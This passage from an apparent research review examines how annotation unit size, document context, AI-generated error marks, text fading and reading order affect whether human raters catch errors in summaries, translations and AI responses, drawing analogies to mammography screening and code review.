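Part of this gain is arithmetic, because averaging many yes-or-no answers cancels out individual disagreements. Suppose two annotators each reject three clauses of a 20-clause summary, with no overlap. Both give the summary 85%, so the spread is zero even though they agree on no errors. For the stories, the two methods also used different annotators, because the researchers reused existing whole-summary ratings. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

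Krishna and colleagues then simulated each annotator judging only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators' scores grew by 30% to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, scores for the biomedical summaries were less consistent than whole-summary ratings.

Judging a random sample of clauses is fairer than reading only the opening, because every clause has the same chance of being read. Sampling works for estimating how many errors a text contains, but not for finding them all. If a response has one wrong date, an annotator who judges a random half of it has a 50% chance of seeing the date. With three annotators and independently chosen halves, the chance that at least one sees it is 87.5%. Krishna and colleagues accept that sampling may fail on summaries with very few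 errors, but say the systems of the time made many. Current models make fewer, so this limitation matters more now.

### Pointing annotators to the source

The stories averaged about 5,200 words, so checking a summary meant reading far more than the summary. To test whether highlighting parts of the story would help, Krishna and colleagues altered 50 summary clauses by changing a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators saw the story with no highlights, with highlights on up to five passages that software had matched to the clause, or with highlights on passages the researchers had picked by hand.

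| | No highlights | Software's highlights | Researchers' highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median time per clause | 41.4 s | 48.2 s | 40.4 s |
| Median time, first five clauses | 115.6 s | 84.6 s | 60.4 s |

The highlights saved time at the start, but annotators soon knew the story well enough to work without them. Accuracy was already high, so it had little room to improve. Krishna and colleagues don't report error detection and false alarms separately.

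In a questionnaire, five annotators who had used highlights on AI-written summaries said the highlights were useful mainly when the summary was right. For weak summaries, one wrote, "the hints were often a mess". Almost all of the annotators said they needed to read the whole source. A false statement often has no passage that supports it, so the annotator has to search the rest of the document before rejecting it. Highlighting evidence therefore saves the most reading on true statements.

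### Three procedures, three sets of errors

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, used shorter texts, so that annotators could easily read everything. They had AI models write 96 summaries, averaging 139 words, of short stories from Reddit. They then looked for errors in three ways:

- Three freelancers judged each sentence. A summary counted as faulty if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
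- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they had settled them.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers considered the list before judging the whole summary.

The researchers reviewed the third set by hand to remove false alarms, then merged the results to get 60 faulty summaries and 36 sound ones. The counts below come from their reported percentages.

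| | Sentence by sentence | Whole summary, researchers | Whole summary, with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Faulty summaries found, out of 60 | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| Faulty summaries that no other procedure found | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sound summaries rejected, out of 36 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The two zeros are there by definition, because the researchers accepted every error from the first two procedures.

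The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly with one another, yet they missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. Errors that all three procedures caught tended to concern the main events of a story. The other errors often concerned small details, such as a wrong pronoun. In one summary, a man calls a woman a Karen, but in the story his husband calls her that. Only the procedure with GPT-4's list caught this error.

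GPT-4's list also misled people. One objection on it was that a summary called a character the victim of a curse when the curse was aimed at her father. Annotators accepted this objection, although the character suffers under the curse too.

Splitting the text may not have helped the freelancers find more errors. In an earlier trial, four people from the same platform judged whole summaries and passed 64% of them, compared with 63.5% under the sentence-by-sentence procedure. The comparison is rough because the voting rules differed. The three main procedures also used different people and different kinds of help, so the table can't isolate the effect of unit size.

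Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining several procedures, and their results show how relying on only one can mislead. Against the sentence-by-sentence labels, the researchers' own judgements had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound summaries) of 69%, barely above an automatic checker's 67%. Against the merged labels, the researchers scored 86% and the checker 65%. The merged labels include the researchers' own findings, which favours them, but the first comparison had counted 19 correct findings as mistakes. The reference labels in the DxHF study carry the same risk. Even the merged labels leave out any error that all three procedures missed.

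### Translations in and out of context

In 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its machine translations of Chinese news were as good as professional ones. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk retested this claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). Professional translators chose between a human and a machine translation. They compared either single sentences in random order or whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese original and judged which version better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and judged which version read better.

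| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Translators showed no significant preference between human and machine translations when they judged meaning from single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations when they judged whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" for the same app. A reader who sees only one sentence can't know that the name changes.

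Agreement between raters did not change in line with this difference. For meaning, kappa was 0.14 with sentences and 0.13 with articles, even though the overall preference had reversed. For the quality of the English, kappa rose from 0.13 with sentences to 0.32 with articles. The study had few raters and no list of known errors, so the inconsistent app name is better evidence than the percentages of what splitting the text hides.

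Missing context can even raise agreement among annotators. Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, had eight professional translators judge machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. In one text, a speech by Michelle Obama, the machine translated "Thank you so much" as the masculine "muito obrigado", but a woman would say "muito obrigada". Every translator who saw the sentence alone judged it free of errors. Translators who had the whole speech found problems, although one still overlooked part of the context.

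The nearest earlier sentence that clearly identifies the speaker as female is 79 sentences back. An interface that showed the previous sentence in grey would not have helped. Castilho also cites a survey of 300 sentences in which over a third needed context beyond the sentence itself, and 23% of those needed more than the two previous sentences.

Castilho compared agreement under three arrangements, using two sets of texts. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

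| | Random sentences | Sentences, whole text visible | One judgement per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, first set | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Meaning, second set | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Better of two translations, first set | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Better of two translations, second set | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Translators agreed about equally well on sentences with and without the surrounding text. They agreed much less when they gave one judgement per text, as in an ordinary pairwise comparison. There were only 14 texts, so the last column is very uncertain. One translator said that some texts had excellent sentences but mistranslated a few key words, and that it was hard to decide which should count for more.

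Keeping the text visible also made the work less tiring. On a scale where 6 means "not at all tiring", translators gave 4.6 to judging sentences in context and 3.8 to judging random ones. In an earlier experiment, *On the Same Page?* (Castilho, 2020) found that scoring a whole document at once was the most tiring option, at 1.8 compared with 3.2 for single sentences.

### The time that context takes

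WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems, changed its scoring interface in 2020. In 2019, annotators scored a document one segment (usually a sentence) at a time and couldn't go back. In 2020, they scored the segments with the whole document on the screen. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares almost 400,000 segment scores from the two years.

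Scoring 200 segments took 66 minutes on average with the old interface and 111 with the new one, an increase of 68%. The increase was 37% for short documents and 74% for long ones. Annotators spent much of the extra time on the first segments, which suggests they were reading ahead. If so, showing one segment at a time is faster largely because people don't read the rest of the document.

Kappa for whole-document scores rose from 0.28 to 0.33, counting scores within 15 points of each other as agreement. Kappa for the average of a document's segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The texts and translation systems also changed between the two years, so the interface may not explain all of these differences. Annotators could correct their segment scores but revised only 1.9% of them.

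### Starting from errors that software has marked

Marking errors is more fine-grained than scoring sentences. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure, known as ESA, in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the translation. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested a version in which GPT-4 marks suspected errors first. Professional translators then remove, change or add marks before scoring.

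| | Ordinary ESA | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Marked a planted error that the AI had left unmarked | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the damaged version below the original | 86% | 76% |

Zouhar and colleagues report that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in time per error comes from dividing the time by a larger number of errors, because GPT-4 supplied 1.51 marks per segment. Agreement between annotators rose partly because they all started from the same marks.

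The planted errors test whether people still read unmarked text. Translators with AI marks were more likely to mark these errors, whereas people with marks in the visual search experiments were less likely to find unmarked targets. However, the planted text was nonsense, such as a sentence about a meeting that ended with "squirrels are never". A wrong deadline in fluent prose is much easier to overlook. Translators with AI marks were also less likely to give the damaged version a lower score, even though they were more likely to mark its errors.

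When GPT-4 marked nothing in a segment, translators added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues infer from this that GPT-4 misses few errors, and suggest that skipping such segments could save up to 24% of the budget. But the 88% could also mean that translators simply trusted unmarked text. They did react to obvious failures, accepting 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after.

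*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep false marks. MQM is similar to ESA but more detailed, because annotators also assign each error a category. The researchers took one document per language pair and added major-error marks to words that no human had flagged. Translators kept an average of 12.8% of these false marks for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people kept a great many, including one who kept 78.8%.

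Most translators also kept looking for errors themselves. For every 100 AI marks, they added 174 for Chinese to English and 202 for English to German. After deletions, the totals were roughly 245 and 277, compared with about 270 when people started without AI marks. The AI marks therefore didn't greatly change how many errors people found, and they reduced annotation time by only 12% in one language pair and 2% in the other.

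A second reading was more productive. When translators reviewed their own earlier annotations, they added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 they had made and deleted only about ten. Riley and colleagues conclude that reviewing existing marks helps mainly by finding missed errors, which suggests that people should read more rather than less.

AI marks do not appear to have become standard. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto standards in WMT campaigns, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) names ESA, not its AI-assisted version, as that year's human evaluation method. Zouhar and Kocmi list the title of the 2026 findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests a move towards showing several translations together.

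AI marks may also be less reliable when the texts come from AI models. GPT-4's own marks and the AI-assisted human scores both ranked a GPT-4 system first, and Zouhar and colleagues warn of a bias towards systems built on the model that does the marking. That model might also miss the kinds of error it makes itself.

### What each unit size exposes and hides

| What the annotator judges | Easier to notice | Easier to miss |
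|---|---|---|
| A claim or clause | A wrong name, number or negation | Missing content, and conditions stated elsewhere |
| A sentence shown alone | Bad grammar, and meaning lost within the sentence | Changing terms, contradictions, and pronouns or genders that depend on other sentences |
| A sentence with the whole text visible | All of the above, if the annotator reads the rest | Content missing from the whole text |
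| A whole text, with one verdict | Missing topics, contradictions and poor structure | Small errors in a long text |

Any method that scores text piece by piece has difficulty detecting missing content, because there is no piece to reject. Krishna and colleagues' score is the share of clauses that are faithful to the source, so a summary that left out the end of the story could still get 100%. Similarly, every sentence in a chatbot's response could be correct even if the response never told the tenant about a deadline for filing a claim.

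Contradictions are a bigger problem in chatbot responses than in summaries. If two sentences in a summary conflict, an annotator can check each against the source text and reject the false one. A chatbot's response often has no source text, so the conflict may be the annotator's only clue that something is wrong.

Showing the whole text makes these errors visible, but people can still overlook them. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how often professional annotators, working mostly on long segments, marked overlapping passages with the same type of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions and only 0.08 for inconsistencies. Some annotators may have put the same problem in different categories, but the low score for inconsistencies suggests that one person often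 misses an inconsistency that another has found.

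## Where readers look and how aids fare in regular use

When software faded the less important words in a passage, students in an eye-tracking study spent less time on those words but hardly any more on the dark ones. Eye tracking records where people look, which accuracy and agreement scores don't measure. Most of the other evidence about skipping comes from usage logs, such as those of Gooding and colleagues, or from participants' remarks, such as those in Gero and colleagues' study. There is also evidence from everyday work in breast screening and code review, though neither is much like comparing two AI responses.

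### Fading the less important words

Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, developed a way to fade text instead of summarising it. Their method is called grammar-preserving text saliency modulation, or GP-TSM, and it works on one paragraph at a time:

1. GPT-4 deletes words that add little to the meaning, with instructions to keep the text readable and not to add or change any words. It does this eight times.
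2. The software compares each shortened version with the original and undoes any rewording.
3. It scores each version on four measures: similarity in meaning to the original, closeness to a target length, how little GPT-4 had reworded it, and grammar.
4. The version with the best average score goes through the same steps again, until GPT-4 finds nothing more to delete.

Words deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, words deleted later appear in darker greys, and words never deleted stay black. The black words alone should still form complete sentences.

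Gu and colleagues point out that a summary doesn't show readers what it has left out. Faded text stays legible, so readers can see what the software chose to fade and read it anyway if they disagree. An early version had a slider that hid the faintest words, but the researchers removed it, partly because readers can't question the software's choice without seeing which words it hid.

Fading can still draw attention away from an error. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, "The bridge opened" is a complete sentence, so GPT-4 could easily delete "in May 1935" in an early round. The wrong date would then appear in pale grey.

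In the main test, 18 people read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and answered four questions on each. They read one passage as plain text, one with GP-TSM and one with a simpler method that faded common words. They scored significantly better with GP-TSM than with plain text, and finished in about 8 minutes instead of 9¼. They scored significantly worse with the simpler method than with plain text, although it faded a similar share of the words to GP-TSM.

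These participants knew from the questions what to look for, but a rater doesn't know in advance which detail might be wrong. The passages also had no planted errors, so the higher scores show better comprehension, not better error detection.

The legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) expected GP-TSM to help them skim, and several said it resembled their own highlighting. But some worried about using it for a first reading. One mentioned terms such as "at least", and another mentioned the difference between "must" and "may". Software could fade "at least" and leave a sentence grammatical, but in a contract the phrase can change how much someone owes.

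### Where skimmers looked

*Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024) describes the eye-tracking follow-up. After the researchers explained the interface, twenty-four students read GRE passages one paragraph at a time, some in plain text and some with fading. The table compares the same words in the two versions, grouped by their shade in the faded one.

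| Shade in the faded version | Time per word, plain | Time per word, faded | Words skipped, plain | Words skipped, faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 291 ms | 304 ms | 30% | 25% |
| Darkest grey | 302 ms | 270 ms | 21% | 25% |
| Dark grey | 277 ms | 195 ms | 35% | 45% |
| Light grey | 296 ms | 193 ms | 29% | 39% |
| Lightest grey | 289 ms | 184 ms | 28% | 44% |

Students spent about a third less time on the lightest words than on the same words in plain text, but only 4% more on the black words. They did not use most of the time they saved on the faded text to read the rest more closely.

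The trend in reading time was statistically significant, but the trend in skipping was not (p = 0.08). The researchers tested each trend on only five averages, one per shade, so even a strong pattern could fall short of significance.

Students found the task less demanding with fading, but their comprehension did not clearly improve. They answered an average of 0.71 out of two questions correctly with fading and 0.62 with plain text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

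The students didn't always follow the shading. They tended to look at faded words such as "however" and "therefore", at some of the words in any long faded stretch, and at the beginning and end of each paragraph. Some students departed from the shading much more than others, and those students often reread the text. Of these habits, only rereading might help a reader catch a wrong date in a short faded phrase in the middle of a paragraph.

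This study was small, but there is little to compare it with, because only a few eye-tracking studies have examined how highlighting changes reading (*Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, 2024).

### Taking unmarked text as sound

Readers may also assume that unmarked text has nothing wrong with it. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights fallacies, such as personal attacks and appeals to popularity, in online discussions. For each highlight, it suggests web searches and questions to think about.

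Eighteen people used the extension on one Reddit post and read another without it. They had 15 minutes per post to choose two dubious passages and write messages about them for future readers. With the extension, they started more searches (an average of 4.1 instead of 2.9) and looked at more results (6.3 instead of 4.4). Some of these searches took only a click on a suggestion. The researchers didn't measure whether people judged the passages correctly, so the extra checking may not have made their judgments more accurate.

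One participant worried that readers might think "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate". The study did not test whether readers think this. But another participant noticed unsupported statements that the extension had failed to highlight, so a reader who made this assumption could have been misled.

The researchers connect the worry to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people overestimate the accuracy of items without warnings. Highlights can also make people too suspicious. Three participants said they had treated a passage as false because it contained a fallacy, although a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

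To reduce the implied truth effect, the researchers propose letting people read the plain text first, with a small chart at the end summarising the fallacies. The highlights would appear only after the reader used the chart. The researchers also suggest a short delay before the highlights appear, to discourage over-reliance, and a way for readers to vote against a highlight they think is wrong.

Kunar's findings give some support to the proposal to show highlights later, since participants missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had given a first answer. But Lim, Kim and Perrault, who have not tested the new design, warn that people may resist correction once they have formed a view, and that users tend to dislike a deliberate delay. Voting could remove a bad highlight, but it would not reveal an error that nobody had marked.

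### Where raters look without an aid

Researchers have also tracked the eyes of people choosing between AI responses, but only with plain interfaces. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, had 24 people read pairs of responses in a laboratory, one response at a time, and then choose the better one. The responses averaged 58 words, and participants' eyes never settled on about half the words. Some of this skipping is normal. The GP-TSM follow-up cites research showing that people skip about a third of words in ordinary English reading, often because the words are short or easy to predict.

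In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 crowdworkers as they read AI responses, some of them side by side. People quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over the text, but with longer ones they spent more of their time on the early part. Some barely read the response at all. The researchers had filtered out data in which people viewed too little of the text, so the original group probably skipped more than the results show.

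Chang and colleagues conclude that layout also changes where people look. People concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but in the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. However, webcams are imprecise. De Langis and colleagues tracked the mouse instead because they consider webcams unsuitable for recording the small eye movements of reading.

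The mouse data also show that raters re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer to confirm that their choice is good rather than check that the other response is worse. If so, re-reading is less likely to reveal an error in the rejected response than one in the favourite. The researchers also suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each response, which would discourage skipping but add work.

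People who skim ordinary documents also favour the beginning. *Text Skimming* reports experiments in which they spent more time on text that came early in a paragraph, near the top of a page or on an earlier page, and interprets this as satisficing.

None of these studies tested a reading aid, so they can't show whether one would help raters catch more errors. They do suggest that a mark could be most useful near the end of a response. The simple model of marked and unmarked errors given earlier doesn't account for where in a text an error occurs. A rater will probably read the first paragraph anyway, so marking an error there adds little, but marking one in the last paragraph could lead the rater to read a passage they would otherwise skip.

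### An analogy from breast screening

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection, the marking software described earlier, for decades. Patterson and Kunar (2024) explain in *The message matters* that it helps people find cancers when it is accurate, but that misses and false alarms both increase when it fails.

Older detection software could produce many marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a study of mammograms from 1996, including 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones. The software marked something in 64% of cases, so at least half of the normal cases must have had a mark. Readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms were marked, even among the normal cases. The marks may have influenced the readers, or the software may have marked features that the readers would have found suspicious anyway.

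The more recent MASAI trial in Sweden had better results. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading for radiologists and no significant rise in false positives.

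The latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7% higher with AI, a statistically significant increase. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Unlike highlighting, MASAI saved work by using fewer second readers, not by having anyone read only part of an image. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted examinations by risk and also gave radiologists decision support. One radiologist read each lower-risk examination and two read each high-risk one. The trial can't show how much the sorting and the decision support each contributed to the improvement.

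In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only examinations with the highest score had a second reader, so the other 55% of interval cancers would have had only one reader.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if the radiologists had not flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, and the AI couldn't draw the radiologists' attention away from any part of the image.

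A similar arrangement for comparing AI responses would let a rater choose without help, then send the pair to a second rater if software flagged a possible error that the first had not reported. This wouldn't reduce the first rater's reading, but it could reduce the number of pairs that need two raters.

### An analogy from code review

Programmers often review each other's changes before adding them to a shared project. Popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically, so a file can come last because of its name. Code review is therefore a useful analogy for the order in which raters see the parts of a response.

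*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 sets of code changes from 138 popular projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of lines added.

Comments don't show whether reviewers missed anything, so the researchers also ran an experiment with planted errors. They asked 106 developers to review five short files without telling them that the first and last each contained a defect. The two faulty files were swapped for some developers.

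One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although a comment above the code said they should get 10% off. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding this defect when its file came last than when it came first. If, for example, half of the developers found it when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when the file came last.

The other defect was a missing "break" command that doubled shipping costs to the UK, and its position made no difference. It may be easier to spot at a glance than the discount defect, which requires a reviewer to compare the discount rule with the comment above it. If so, stopping early does the most harm to checks that require careful reading, such as comparing a legal deadline with the facts in a tenant's question.

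Developers also spent different amounts of time viewing the first and last files. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could start with the files most likely to have problems. An interface that splits responses into segments could do the same, though text is harder to follow out of order. Alternatively, different raters could start with different segments, so that no segment always comes last.

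### What carries over to comparing responses

The findings about attention seem the most likely to apply to raters. Position affects what people check in code, and shading affects what they read in ordinary text, so both probably affect raters too. The accuracy gains in MASAI are weaker evidence because the conditions were so different.

Radiologists train for years to recognise cancers, and missing one can be fatal for the patient. Raters of AI responses may be specialists, but they may also be crowdworkers with no background in the subject. One wrong choice among thousands of pairwise comparisons usually has little effect, so raters have less reason than radiologists to look beyond what an aid has marked.

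Mammography software also has clearer targets. Doctors can eventually confirm many of the cancers that screening missed, and researchers can test the software on those cases. Similarly, in code review, *Does Order Matter?* (2026) uses later bug fixes as a sign that a file may have had a defect. But if a rater overlooks a wrong deadline, often nobody finds out, which makes it harder to improve the marks.

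Errors are also much more common in AI responses than cancers are in screening, where MASAI found five or six per 1,000 women. Kunar notes that people miss a high proportion of rare targets. Raters may therefore find errors more easily than radiologists find cancers, but this advantage could shrink as models make fewer errors.
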